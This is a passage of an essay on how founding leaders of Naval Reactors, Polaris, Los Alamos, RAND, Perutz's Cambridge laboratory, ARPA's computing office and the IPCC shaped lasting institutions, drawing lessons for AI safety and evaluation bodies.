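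To reduce survivorship bias, researchers can list every organisation that started in a given period before looking at who led it. For AI safety, this means tracing groups that lost their funding after a year or never hired anyone. Their founders have mostly moved on to other jobs and have little reason to write about what went wrong.

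## Military programmes: Naval Reactors, Polaris and Los Alamos

Naval Reactors is the office that develops and oversees the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. Its first leader, an engineering officer named Hyman Rickover, ran it from the late 1940s until 1982, when he had just turned 82. There are decades of records on how he won authority, what rules he set and what happened after he left, and no AI safety body has a history that long. But people study Naval Reactors because it succeeded, so survivor bias affects any lesson from it.

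The main account, Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), is an official history. Duncan worked in Rickover's office and came to believe that Rickover was a great man. Rickover had also proposed the earlier official history, *Nuclear Navy, 1946–1962*, which Duncan wrote with Richard Hewlett. Edward Beach, a retired submarine captain who had helped Rickover at the start, wrote the foreword to Duncan's 1990 book and was much harsher about him than Duncan was.

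### How Rickover gained authority

In 1946 the Navy sent Rickover, a captain whose job was laying up surplus warships, to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the wartime atomic bomb project had opened a training school. According to an account by ORNL, the national laboratory there, he told his teachers that he was an idiot and that they should treat him as one. The Navy had sent its people as individuals, and the project's managers scattered them among unconnected jobs. In a 1954 speech, published in full in Yang's *Rickover and Policy Entrepreneurship*, Rickover said he persuaded the managers to assign them all to him. He gave each person a speciality and had the group send a technical report to Washington every two weeks. The students had to learn their subjects to write the reports, and senior people in the Bureau of Ships, which built the Navy's vessels, learned what reactors could do by reading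 them.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Manhattan Project, then cancelled an experimental power reactor at Oak Ridge, leaving its scientists idle. Rickover's group was already there and knew what it wanted, and it got those scientists working on a submarine reactor before officials in Washington noticed.

Rickover was in a weak position, because nobody had authorised the work and the Navy had not said that it wanted a nuclear submarine. He called the document he needed a "hunting license". He compared the Navy Department to a car with six brakes, which cannot move until all six passengers let go. He also advised presenting a plan to a committee one point at a time. If each of five members dislikes a different one of the plan's five points, the whole plan loses by five votes to none, but each point passes by four votes to one when presented separately.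 Beach recalled that Rickover finally got his directive from Admiral Nimitz, the head of the Navy, by bypassing some of his immediate superiors.

By law, nobody could do atomic work without the Atomic Energy Commission's permission. Rickover spent about a year manoeuvring to get a post inside the Commission, then ran both its naval reactors branch and the Navy's nuclear power division with a single staff. In 1954 the Commission supplied about three-quarters of his research and development money. He said that when one agency's rules forbade something, the other's usually allowed it. Yang points out in *Rickover's Lessons* that he could also answer a refusal from either agency by saying that the other considered the matter a priority.

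Congress protected Rickover's career. By 1953 the Navy's promotion boards had declined to make him a rear admiral, which meant he would have to retire. The Senate held up that year's entire promotion list until the secretary of the Navy ordered a special board, which promoted him. Congress also brought about two later promotions, and from 1964, when he was past the normal retirement age, the Navy reappointed him every two years.

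The Senate rescued Rickover before he had delivered a submarine. In 1953 he had a land-based prototype in Idaho, built inside a section of submarine hull. An opinion article in the National Board Bulletin describes its first long test. The reactor ran well for several hours, and Rickover could have stopped and announced a success, but he kept it going for as long as a voyage from North America to Ireland would take. Halfway through, the plant started making worrying noises and his team wanted to stop, but he insisted on finishing the four-day run. When engineers took the plant apart, they found that the reactor was sound but the drive train needed work. A public failure could have ended his career, since an admirals' board was then considering his future.

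The first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, got under way on 17 January 1955 (Williams, 2026, *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*), less than nine years after Rickover arrived at Oak Ridge. According to Yang, the project was three years ahead of the Soviet Union and had no cost overruns.

Rickover probably brought the nuclear submarine forward by some years, but he had much more influence on the kind of organisation that ran it. The bomb project had already shown that people could control a chain reaction, the Oak Ridge physicist Alvin Weinberg reportedly suggested the type of reactor, and the Cold War brought funding. Rickover himself accepted that nuclear propulsion was inevitable. Duncan describes his quarrel with the Bureau of Ships as mainly about timing, because its senior officers thought the technology less ready than he did.

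### The practices he set

Rickover interviewed every officer who wanted to serve in the programme. By the later years, three senior engineers first questioned each candidate for about twenty minutes and wrote separate assessments. Rickover then interviewed the candidate, with the assessments in front of him, to find out whether the candidate could think quickly and answer a question without evasion. Candidates who said "No excuse, sir" when asked about poor grades made him furious, because it was not an answer, and he would have preferred an admission of laziness. He also gave people a chair with shortened front legs, so that they kept sliding forward.

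It is hard to tell how well this worked. In 1954 Rickover claimed that about 60 per cent of the officers he chose turned out well and that 20 per cent would be very good in industry, but he gave no evidence for either number. Beach thought the interviews were a way of asserting dominance. He noted that candidates had already passed a preliminary screening, and that those Rickover rejected were as good as those he took. If that is right, the interviews did little to improve the intake. They may still have affected the officers who got in, who knew from the first day that Rickover would not tolerate bluffing.

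The case for Rickover's training is stronger, because it tested people on the work they would do. New officers spent six months in a classroom and six months operating a real reactor on land, and then had to qualify again on their own ship. About one in ten failed the course. Officers had to pass another examination in Washington before heading a ship's engineering department, and study for three more months before taking command. Nobody could command a nuclear ship without first qualifying as its engineer, except on aircraft carriers, whose captains had to be aviators. For his own office, Rickover preferred new graduates because he thought experienced engineers assumed they already knew all the answers.

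Rickover's system for hearing bad news is his practice most relevant to a body that oversees companies. He had representatives at the laboratories and shipyards, whose assistants sent him weekly reports. The head of a field office saw an assistant's report only after the assistant had signed it. He could add a comment or cross out a paragraph as trivial, but he could not change the wording, and the crossed-out text had to stay legible. Rickover was suspicious of reports that mentioned no problems. The representatives had to telephone on fixed days even when they had nothing to report. Rickover also received a carbon copy of every letter his Washington staff drafted, finished or not.

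Although Rickover screamed at people, he heard about their mistakes quickly, probably because his sources overlapped. A manager who hid a fault had to expect that an assistant, a contractor or an engineer in another section would report it first, and that he would then have to explain both the fault and his silence. Staff have much less reason to speak up in a new organisation whose director says the door is always open but has only one source for each fact.

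Rickover also worried that his representatives would start to see things as the shipyards did. He told one of them not to dine with the contractor's people, or even let their dogs make friends. A representative had to tell the contractor what was wrong but not how to fix it, because a contractor who followed the government's instructions could blame the government for the result. Every so often, with a month or two's warning, a team of about a dozen spent a week auditing a yard's work against written procedures. Sometimes the team followed a single job from the first work order to the last signature. Rickover doubted that the audits did lasting good, because a yard could lose its gains as soon as a less competent commander took over.

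Finally, Rickover made named individuals responsible for the work. Each submarine project had one officer who answered for all of it and stayed for four to seven years, compared with two or three for a normal naval posting. On some forms, the signer certified that he had personally watched the work. In a 1979 article reprinted in Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*, Rickover wrote that shared responsibility means no one is responsible. A committee of independent experts also examined his reactor designs from the beginning, and he thought that even the most dedicated people needed somebody else to check their work.

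### What preserved the practices after 1982

At the end of 1981 the secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, announced that he would not reappoint Rickover. Admiral Kinnaird McKee, a submarine officer whom Rickover had once interviewed and trained, took over on 1 February 1982. On the same day President Reagan's Executive Order 12344 came into effect. It put in writing arrangements that had depended heavily on Rickover's alliances, an example of the shift from personal authority to the authority of an office that Max Weber described.

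The order (Reagan Library, 1982) keeps one director in charge of the programme for both the Navy and the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's part in it. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, so a well-connected generalist would not qualify. The appointment needs the president's approval and lasts eight years, though the two departments' secretaries can shorten or extend it if both agree. Duncan adds that the director has direct access to both secretaries.

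These rules protect a director who brings bad news. A secretary of the Navy who wants a less troublesome director must first persuade another department, and an eight-year term is long enough to include two presidential elections. The rules also fix a problem Rickover had created, which was that in practice nobody could remove him for decades, even though his later appointments formally lasted only two years each. His successors have more formal security than he had, but they are expected to leave when their term ends.

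A president can normally revoke an executive order, but in the 1980s Congress provided that the Naval Reactors order would remain in force until changed by law. The rule also appears in *50 USC 2406*. Congress enacted the provision again in December 2025 (U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025).

The order was not the only reason for the programme's continuity. When Rickover left, the hundred most senior people had been there for fifteen years on average, and nearly all of the senior staff he had trained were still there two years later. The growth of the fleet had also forced him, well before he left, to make some of his methods work without him. In the early years his own staff examined the crew of every nuclear ship. By 1964 there were too many ships for them to do this, and his deputy, William Wegner, later worked out a plan for boards of experienced fleet officers to take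 over. Rickover gave up the examinations reluctantly, and kept the right to choose every board member and see every report.

The training also continues. *Nuclear Power Training Unit Ballston Spa Conducts Change of Command* (Rabbipal, February 2026) reported that a site in New York State had certified more than 200 new operators since it resumed teaching after a gap of seven and a half years. This is only partly evidence of imprinting, because reactors are as dangerous as they were in 1955 and any sensible director would have reasons to keep training strict. The double post is a better example, because Rickover devised it to get round the Commission and it still exists half a century after the Commission ended.

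### The safety record

By 31 January 1982, the day before McKee took over, the programme had accumulated more than 2,300 reactor-years of operation and 49 million miles at sea. Duncan writes that no naval reactor had ever had an accident and that no release of radioactivity had harmed public health or safety. In July 2026 Williams reported that the distance had passed 179 million miles, still without a reactor accident or a release that harmed people or the environment. By these figures, nearly three-quarters of the distance came after Rickover left, which is the best evidence that his practices outlasted him.

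Both claims come from sources close to the programme. Duncan's book was an official history, and Williams is a former submarine officer who heads the federal agency that supports the programme. The claims also concern only the reactors, and two nuclear submarines, the Thresher and the Scorpion, sank in the 1960s with everyone aboard. Surveys of the wrecks found no sign of leakage from the reactor fuel. However, the inquiry into the Thresher could not establish the immediate cause of its loss, and even Beach calls Duncan's treatment of that disaster "defensive".

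Outsiders have checked parts of the record. The Environmental Protection Agency surveyed American harbours and confirmed the Navy's findings. After a Boston newspaper reported in 1978 that an unusual number of nuclear workers at the Portsmouth shipyard had died of leukaemia, federal health agencies investigated and found no link between radiation exposure and deaths. The affair also brought to light a report, signed by Rickover, that severely criticised radiation control at Portsmouth. He had signed it two months before he described the yards' strict controls to Congress. He explained that the yard met the federal rules and that he thought it could do better. The report shows that his staff recorded bad news, but Congress learned of the criticism only because an anti-nuclear group obtained a copy.

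Military discipline alone does not explain Naval Reactors' safety record. An accident at a small American army reactor killed three men, and the Soviet and Russian navies had a series of reactor accidents. Money may explain more, since Rickover would rip out finished work if he only suspected a fault, which few organisations can afford to do. He also gave up some performance for safety. In 1957 the head of the Bureau of Ships proposed thinner shielding to save weight, but Rickover kept to his decision to hold sailors' radiation exposure within civilian limits.

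### What it cost

Williams counts Rickover among his heroes but writes that many people in the Navy and the defence industry despised him. Beach describes executives who became servile because Rickover controlled the contracts. Some of Rickover's engineers left exhausted and bitter. He held that people should argue technical questions without regard to rank, and by several accounts they did, often loudly. But an officer or executive who failed to defer to his final decision could lose his job.

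This also affected the succession. Beach writes that Rickover meant to stay until he died and got rid of each potential heir as soon as he identified one. The Navy gave up trying to beat him and waited for him to go. Rickover did not think the programme would succeed without his constant pressure, which is a damaging admission after more than thirty years in charge. It did continue without him, because a large group of experienced people had worked under him and the politicians above him were willing to write the rules down. A young organisation with a dozen staff has no comparable group of experienced people and no politicians willing to write down its rules.

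His control over reactor development raises another doubt, because critics accused Naval Reactors of blocking smaller, lighter and cheaper designs. Duncan replies that the office studied the alternatives and found them unsuitable, and that other navies and most civilian power stations also chose pressurised water. That is a fair answer, but the office was judging alternatives to a design on which it had already staked its reputation.

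In May 1985 Lehman, who had removed Rickover, censured him for accepting gifts, mostly from General Dynamics, whose Electric Boat division was the country's main builder of attack and missile submarines. Rickover acknowledged some of them. A few were personal items, but most were travel, lodging and small mementos that he gave to others. Lehman said there was no evidence that the gifts had led Rickover to lower his standards, and a journalist's book on Rickover and General Dynamics reached the same conclusion. Still, Rickover forbade his representatives to have dinner with a contractor, and apparently nobody could enforce a similar rule on him.

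### Polaris and Los Alamos

Polaris, the programme that put ballistic missiles on submarines, shows that a naval office could succeed with a very different style. The Navy set up its Special Projects Office in 1955 under Rear Admiral William Raborn, and the first missile submarine went on patrol in 1960. The office became famous for modern management, above all for PERT, a technique that maps a project as a network of tasks and works out which chain of them determines the finishing date. Engineers gave three guesses for each task, and a formula combined them:

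expected time = (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) / 6

A task that might take 2, 4 or 12 weeks would have an expected time of 5 weeks.

The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky found in *The Polaris System Development* (1972) that these methods did much less to run the work than people believed. The charts and computers were useful mainly because they convinced Congress and the Pentagon that the office's managers had everything under control, so neither interfered. Sapolsky gave more of the credit for the programme's success to the office's political skill and to wide agreement that the country needed the missile.

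Rickover threw most advertisements for management courses in the bin and would have welcomed this finding. But the same caution applies to him, because stories about his sawn-off chairs also impressed outsiders. The officials who trusted the Polaris office were right to, but the charts were a poor reason, since a badly run office could have bought the same ones. For the same reason, a published framework or dashboard is often weak evidence that an AI safety body is competent.

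Two people filled the founder's role at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole bomb project for the army, chose the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as director in 1942. Oppenheimer had hardly any administrative experience and no Nobel Prize. Groves wrote in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that the missing prize worried people, because the heads of the project's other main laboratories had one. Security officers objected to Oppenheimer's left-wing associations, but Groves overruled them. Groves judged Oppenheimer by talking to him about what the laboratory would need, and gave less weight to the credentials that outsiders would have used.

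The army originally planned to put the scientists in uniform. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists whom Oppenheimer badly wanted, objected that military rank would interfere with scientific argument. Bacher agreed to come only on the understanding that he would resign on the day the laboratory became military. The army never carried out its plan. The staff remained civilians, and the University of California ran the laboratory under contract, though Groves still controlled the money and the security rules. Keeping the laboratory civilian, as particular recruits had demanded, therefore helped recruitment, as did Oppenheimer's charm and the war. Many physicists feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and no director of an AI safety body can count on a motive that strong. Oppenheimer left in late 1945, and his successor, Norris Bradbury, led the laboratory for the next 25 years.

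### A Rickover for AI?

Two serving naval officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, complained in War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* that no single officer was answerable for getting AI into the fleet. They wanted the Navy to appoint one, with control over the programme's structure, training and admissions. This officer would draw extra authority from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was still being set up, much as Rickover had from the Atomic Energy Commission. McLemore and Jimenez also argued that the Navy could compete for technical staff only by training its own people and offering them the most interesting problems.

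McLemore and Jimenez borrow the right parts of the story, since they treat the double post and the training as seriously as the personality. Their aim is to get AI-enabled weapons into service and have sailors operate them safely. The analogy suits that aim because the Navy would own the systems and command the people using them. But it gives no guidance on how an evaluator should deal with a company that owns the model and can refuse to share it, and McLemore and Jimenez themselves expected private companies to keep leading in AI.

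Yang, another admirer, uses Rickover to argue that reformers of American government should care more about recruiting able people than about changing procedures. The article in the National Board Bulletin says that "we will need more Rickovers" wherever a technology is promising but leaves little margin for safety, and suggests looking at which risks candidates have taken and why. Such people are hard to identify beforehand, because plenty of people are abrasive, tireless and sure of themselves, and most of them do not match his safety record. Beach admired what Rickover achieved but thought that the Navy could not stand many such men in one generation.

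The greatest difference between naval reactors and AI is who the customer is. The American government was the only buyer of Rickover's submarines, and nobody could legally work on atomic energy without its permission. A contractor who defied Rickover could lose the business. An AI developer has private investors and millions of customers, and an evaluator who displeases it may lose access to its models.

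Rickover also controlled the hardware. Two large laboratories worked almost entirely for him, and he could stop a submarine's reactor from starting until he was satisfied with its crew. The basic technology had matured by the end of 1957, so his office spent the next quarter of a century improving its control of one type of reactor, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. His inspectors could X-ray a weld and compare radiation doses with a published limit, but there is no agreed limit on how often an AI model may deceive its users. His staff were also easier to keep, because many of his engineers owed the Navy four or five years of service, while an AI researcher can resign and join a competitor within a month.

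After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in March 1979, Rickover faced the question of whether his methods would work in private industry. A presidential commission asked for his views, and in August he spent six hours with executives of electricity companies. He warned against copying specific naval procedures, but rejected the idea that only a military organisation could be so disciplined. He had some evidence from Shippingport, a civilian power station that his office had developed, where he kept a representative who had no other duties and could shut the plant down. One executive disliked the idea of giving an outsider that power. Rickover replied that the representative had used it only twice since 1957, and someone from the company that ran Shippingport admitted that the arrangement had not been a burden.

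Rickover urged the companies to set up their own technical body to enforce standards, and insisted that it must not settle for whatever the weakest member would accept. Duncan reports that Rickover doubted that they would follow his example. The companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations at the end of that year, and its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, whom Rickover had chosen to command the Nautilus. The institute had an advantage that a similar body for AI companies would lack at present, because every member needed a federal licence to run a reactor and the regulator could revoke it.

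## Research laboratories, funding offices and expert panels

Like most AI safety bodies, RAND, Max Perutz's laboratory in Cambridge, the Pentagon's first computing office and the United Nations' climate panel had no power comparable to Rickover's authority to keep a reactor shut down. They produced studies, grants and reports, which people were mostly free to ignore. Their first leaders had to win influence in other ways, and the way they chose strongly affected what happened after they left.

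### RAND and its sponsors

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted to keep the civilian scientists who had helped plan its bombing. They had recommended stripping the armour from B-29 bombers to make them faster, against official doctrine, and more planes returned. *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* (Prasad and Schneider) describes how Arnold and a colleague found $10 million in unspent war funds to hire such people permanently. By March 1946 Project RAND was running as a separate division of the Douglas Aircraft Company. Its contract promised the military "independent objective analyses" (Hounshell, 1997, *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*).

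Douglas, an aircraft manufacturer, was an odd place for RAND to do independent analysis, because it wanted to sell bombers to the Air Force while RAND advised the Air Force on them. By 1948 Douglas's managers had decided that the apparent conflict of interest was hurting the company's chances of winning contracts, and RAND's researchers were uneasy in a firm organised around products. RAND became a non-profit corporation on 14 May 1948 and took over the Air Force contract on 1 November, according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*. An interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation and a bank loan the foundation guaranteed gave RAND $1 million in operating capital (Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*).

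After separating from Douglas, RAND still depended on the Air Force, which at first supplied 95 per cent of its outside funding. The terms of that money gave RAND its freedom. According to Prasad and Schneider, Air Force contracts took up 56 per cent of RAND's work in the 1950s, other sponsors' projects took up 7 per cent, and the remaining 37 per cent was research RAND chose itself and paid for from its contract profits. Department heads received a budget and decided whom to hire.

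Steady money also let RAND survive a bad start that might have closed a group living on one-year grants. Its first large study compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs, and was of little use to war planners. But in 1954, a study led by Albert Wohlstetter found that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy American bombers at their overseas bases, and recommended keeping them in the United States. General Curtis LeMay, who had helped Arnold to set up RAND and now commanded the bombers, resisted. Wohlstetter went over his head to the Pentagon's leaders, who accepted the recommendations in full.

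RAND also told the Air Force that the Navy's Polaris missiles were better than Air Force bombers, although the Air Force had commissioned the study to show the opposite. Such findings are good evidence of independence, but a former chairman of RAND's board said in an oral history published by Columbia University Libraries (2006) that there was no way to get its results considered without relationships at the top. Senior officers visited Santa Monica, and promising younger ones took part in the studies. If an evaluator avoids all contact with developers for fear of capture, nobody at the developers may read its reports.

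The relationship nearly broke down in 1962. Congress was pressing the Air Force to spend less on consultants, and Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert tried to rein RAND in. RAND's president, Franklin Collbohm, a former Douglas engineer who had helped to found it, replied that the Air Force could give RAND what it wanted or close it down immediately. Zuckert's deputy gave in, complaining of "a gun at our head". The threat worked because, as Hounshell writes, the Air Force had become highly dependent on RAND. If an evaluator gave an AI developer the same ultimatum, the developer could probably let the evaluator close.

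RAND had already begun looking for other customers, partly because the Air Force had frozen its budget in 1959. Collbohm wanted to stick to military work, and in 1965 he turned down a federal education official's request for research on teaching. The board disagreed. Its chairman had set a goal of earning at least half of RAND's income from non-military projects, according to the same Columbia University Libraries interview. Time's *Top Hand at Rand* reported Collbohm's departure as a retirement, but Prasad and Schneider write that the board pushed him out.

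Under his successor, the economist Henry Rowen, RAND moved into social policy, and by 1972 almost half of its projects were in social science. The new clients expected different standards of work and brought more administration. When RAND proposed reforms to the New York police, police unions pressured it into retracting them. Its output in applied mathematics fell to very little in the 1970s and later stopped. RAND is still large and respected, with revenue of more than $350 million in 2022, but few people would now call it the world's most productive research organisation. When RAND went from one generous funder to several, it lost much of the freedom that the first had paid for, although advisers often tell new bodies to find several funders so that none can control them.

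The Cold War may explain part of RAND's early success. In 1950 the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied more than 90 per cent of federal research money, and Prasad and Schneider think nobody could recreate those conditions. Money can't be the whole explanation, because the same military budgets paid for several imitators and, in Hounshell's judgement, none matched RAND. But RAND came first and had its pick of the scientists leaving war work, so its lead may owe as much to its early start as to its management.

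### Perutz's laboratory

Max Perutz, a Viennese chemist, led what became the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, from 1947 to 1979. The Medical Research Council, Britain's public funder of medical research, paid for it. In *The Medical Research Council, Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, Perutz recalled a visit by a Soviet delegation in the late 1950s, when his unit worked in a shabby prefabricated hut. The visitors asked where the staff worked in winter. They assumed that he had recruited two scientists from each discipline, and were disappointed to hear that the unit had grown haphazardly and that he let people follow their interests.

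Perutz chose researchers carefully, though he may not have planned their research. Corporate Rebels' *What Can Business Learn From The World's Best Research Institutes?* quotes his rule of "No politics, no committees, no reports, no referees, no interviews". A few people of good judgement would pick gifted and highly motivated researchers instead. The laboratory therefore did most of its screening when it hired people and largely trusted them afterwards. This saves a great deal of time if the choices are good, but leaves few later checks to catch a bad one.

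His own career supported the case for patient funding. He began studying haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, in the 1930s and did not work out the outline of its structure until 1959. A funder who reviewed the project every three years would have had about seven chances to cancel it by then.

Perutz also kept time for his own research by persuading the Council to make him chairman of a small governing board, which rarely met, instead of director. He believed that seeing the head of the laboratory at the bench was good for staff morale. Goodall's finding that universities did better under more-cited scholars fits this belief, though Perutz had a much lighter administrative load than a university head. He still did some paperwork, and according to The Independent, one of his reports convinced the Council to build the large laboratory that opened in 1962. He could spare his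 staff from writing reports partly because he was good at writing them himself.

This way of working outlasted Perutz. Each of his successors had worked at the laboratory before taking charge of it, from Sydney Brenner in 1979 to Jan Löwe, who arrived as a junior researcher in 1996 and became director in 2018 (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology). By 2013, 13 of its staff scientists had shared in nine Nobel prizes (*In praise of egalitarianism*, Physics Today, 2013). One of them was Venki Ramakrishnan, who joined twenty years after Perutz stepped down and won in 2009. Naval Reactors also passed to someone its first leader had trained, but an executive order fixed the qualifications for that job, whereas the Cambridge laboratory seems to have needed only habit and a supply of internal candidates.

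The rival explanation is that molecular biology was ready for a breakthrough. Physicists were moving into biology after the war, X-ray methods had improved, and the first computers could handle the calculations. Some of the scientists had also proved themselves elsewhere. Frederick Sanger, for example, already had a Nobel prize when he moved into the new building. The timing explains the early prizes better than the later ones.

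Perutz's scientists could find out whether they were right, because other laboratories could check a proposed protein structure against measurements. An AI safety group often has no such check, which is the harder problem with copying him. If the group gives up reports and referees, it also loses some of the few warnings it would get.

### Licklider's two years at ARPA

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Pentagon created after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, opened a computing office in 1962. Its first head was a psychologist, J. C. R. Licklider. In Aspray and Norberg's *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988), he recalled that he and a colleague both thought the job important but neither wanted to leave his research, so they tossed a coin. He arrived in October to find a secretary, a budget of about $14 million and a single existing contract, which took up at least half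 the money.

The Pentagon wanted better computing for military command, while Licklider's aim was for people to use computers directly instead of handing in punched cards and waiting for a printout. He argued that nobody could direct a battle while writing a program. Whenever he could, he got officials to call his mission "interactive computing" instead of command and control. ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, had far bigger programmes to worry about and asked only for periodic reports, an approach Licklider called "benign neglect".

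He decided to fund about ten laboratories. None could do much with less than about $300,000, because each needed a computer and people to run it. He also wanted several of them near one another, because he had noticed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that when only one group was working on something new, nobody knew whether to believe it.

Licklider chose people less systematically than he budgeted. When he was recruiting young psychologists in the 1950s, he gave them a test of verbal analogies and tried to hire anyone who scored 85 or more. He could hardly test professors, so he relied on conference talks he had heard, universities' reputations and recommendations from people he trusted. As an official, he was not supposed to write proposals for applicants. He got round this by touring universities to ask whether they wanted a surplus air-defence computer. Nobody did, but the conversations led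 to proposals. When a good researcher could not write a convincing one, Licklider practically wrote it himself. He avoided funding his previous employer, the consulting firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, even after one of its founders complained to ARPA.

Other military research offices drew up and monitored the contracts, so he needed almost no staff. He believed that one project had gone from idea to signed contract in two weeks. A colonel dealt with the many people who asked for money. Perhaps one in thirty or forty of them had anything worth funding.

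*J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) shows that Licklider was more directive than his successor, Ivan Sutherland, remembered. Sutherland described him as someone who found the best people and let them decide what to work on. But eight of the first nine organisations that the office funded in 1963 did work related to time-sharing, which lets many people use one large computer at once. The 1961 study that led to the office had not mentioned time-sharing. When Douglas Engelbart, who later became famous for the computer mouse, proposed to build an interactive workstation around a local computer, Licklider had him connect a display to a distant time-shared machine instead. Engelbart called the first year very unproductive. Licklider's grantees had wide freedom as long as they accepted his view of where computing was going. That shared direction probably helped turn scattered projects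 into a field, but it set back Engelbart's group.

Licklider planned to stay for one year but left in 1964, after eighteen months according to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, or two years by his own account. He never meant to make a career in Washington, and said most of his colleagues would rather spend government money in a laboratory than hand it out. The short stay affected what he funded. He hurried to commit money so that nobody could take it away. He wanted to promise each laboratory three years of support, but setting aside the money in advance would have cut what he could start by two-thirds. He also put money into projects that others had begun, including a time-sharing system at MIT that the Navy was already paying for, because he needed something to demonstrate before he left. He claimed no technical achievement as his own, and thought choosing Sutherland might have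 been the best thing he did.

Sutherland was 26 and an army first lieutenant. In Aspray's *An Interview with Ivan Sutherland* (1989), he said he had at first refused the job as too big for him, and believed he got it because nobody else would take it. ARPA had to move a colonel elsewhere because he could not properly report to a lieutenant. Sutherland inherited four main contracts with strong researchers, asked them for advice and had "no great battles to fight". By 1989 he thought the senior people best suited to the job would have to halve their pay and sell their investments to take it, so he recommended appointing promising younger people who had less to give up. A government AI institute that competes with developers for staff has the same problem, and his solution may be more realistic than matching the developers' salaries.

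Licklider had also wanted to link computers in what he called an "intergalactic" network. Sutherland tried to start one by getting the University of California, Los Angeles, to connect its three large computers. He thought the attempt failed because the people there did not want it. The idea survived in the office until later heads, Robert Taylor and Larry Roberts, found researchers who wanted a network, and the result was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Running contracts, a community of researchers who knew one another and successors who already believed in the programme kept it going from one head to the next for a decade or so. Licklider returned for a second term in 1974, but conditions at the office had changed, and in 1986 ARPA merged the office's functions into other offices.

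Sutherland's account also supports a rival explanation. He said that everyone at the Pentagon thought computing was important, and that his superiors were unsure enough about it to leave it alone. His budget rose from about $13 million to $15 or $16 million, and he never had to cut anything. Computers were also improving regardless of what ARPA did. Licklider's group at his old firm had estimated that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two years, or grew sixteenfold in eight. At that rate, somebody would have made interactive computing affordable before long. Licklider probably made it happen sooner and influenced who developed it, much as Rickover did with the nuclear submarine.

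### The climate panel

Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist, was the first chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, from 1988 to 1997. Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the Environment Programme, had set the panel up to assess published research for governments. It does no research of its own. Its procedure, which it has tightened since Bolin's time, works roughly like this:

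1. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. For each part of the assessment, a group of scientists elected by governments chooses the authors from these nominations.
2. The authors write a draft, and outside experts comment on it. Experts and governments then comment on a second draft.
3. The authors respond to every comment, and separate review editors check that they have dealt with the comments properly.
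4. The authors draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates go through it line by line with the authors present and must agree on every sentence. They accept the long chapters as a whole, without rewriting them.

The chair cannot rewrite a chapter, and anyone who dislikes a conclusion has to challenge hundreds of authors and their record of answered comments. But the chair can still influence the wording. In Madrid in November 1995, delegates argued at length over how to describe the human effect on climate. Participants credit Bolin, the chair, with the adjective they finally accepted in the phrase "a discernible human influence on global climate".

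In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz attacked the procedure in the Wall Street Journal, accusing the panel of removing expressions of doubt from a chapter after governments had accepted it. The chapter's lead author, Benjamin Santer, had made the changes in response to comments from governments and reviewers, and Bolin and two colleagues defended him in print. The panel's rules allowed the revisions but were not clear enough to settle the argument quickly. The panel added review editors a few years later.

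The more common criticism of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is that government approval weakens the text. In Berlin in 2014, delegates reviewing a report's summary removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that about three-quarters of the summary's section on that subject had been cut because governments would not approve anything controversial. The full report kept the missing material, so approval had not suppressed the research. But most ministers and journalists read only the summary, so approval did weaken what they read.

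In return, the panel gets statements that governments cannot easily disown. If oil exporters and low-lying island states have both accepted a statement, it probably does not exaggerate the risk. Readers can infer much less from the absence of a statement, because the evidence may have been weak or a single delegation may have objected.

The removal of Bolin's successor, the atmospheric chemist Robert Watson, tested the arrangement. In a 2001 memo to the White House, ExxonMobil asked whether the United States could have Watson replaced. The Bush administration did not renominate him, and in 2002 governments elected Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, instead. The panel's findings did not soften after it lost its outspoken chair. The next assessment, in 2007, called it "very likely" that human emissions had caused most of the recent warming, where the previous one had said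 "likely". More research had come in by then, but removing the chair had evidently not stopped the authors from reporting it. Unlike the rules at Naval Reactors, which protect the director, the climate panel's procedure largely protected its findings when it lost its chair.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had good procedures, but they did not prevent every mistake. Its 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 2010 a review by the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, recommended stronger management and limiting each chair to one assessment.

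Shardul Agrawala's history of the panel's origins (1998) gives the American government a large part in them. Some of its officials wanted governments to have more control over the panel than they had over an earlier, independent group of scientists. On this account, the approval rule that later gave the panel's findings such weight began partly as a way to restrain the scientists. The timing also helped, because governments had just agreed a treaty to protect the ozone layer and the United States had a very hot summer in 1988. Bolin's contribution was to get leading scientists to take part, to keep the panel to assessment instead of advocacy, and to press for more authors from developing countries.

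### The International AI Safety Report

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to support a similar assessment for AI. The British government commissioned it and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning, to chair it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

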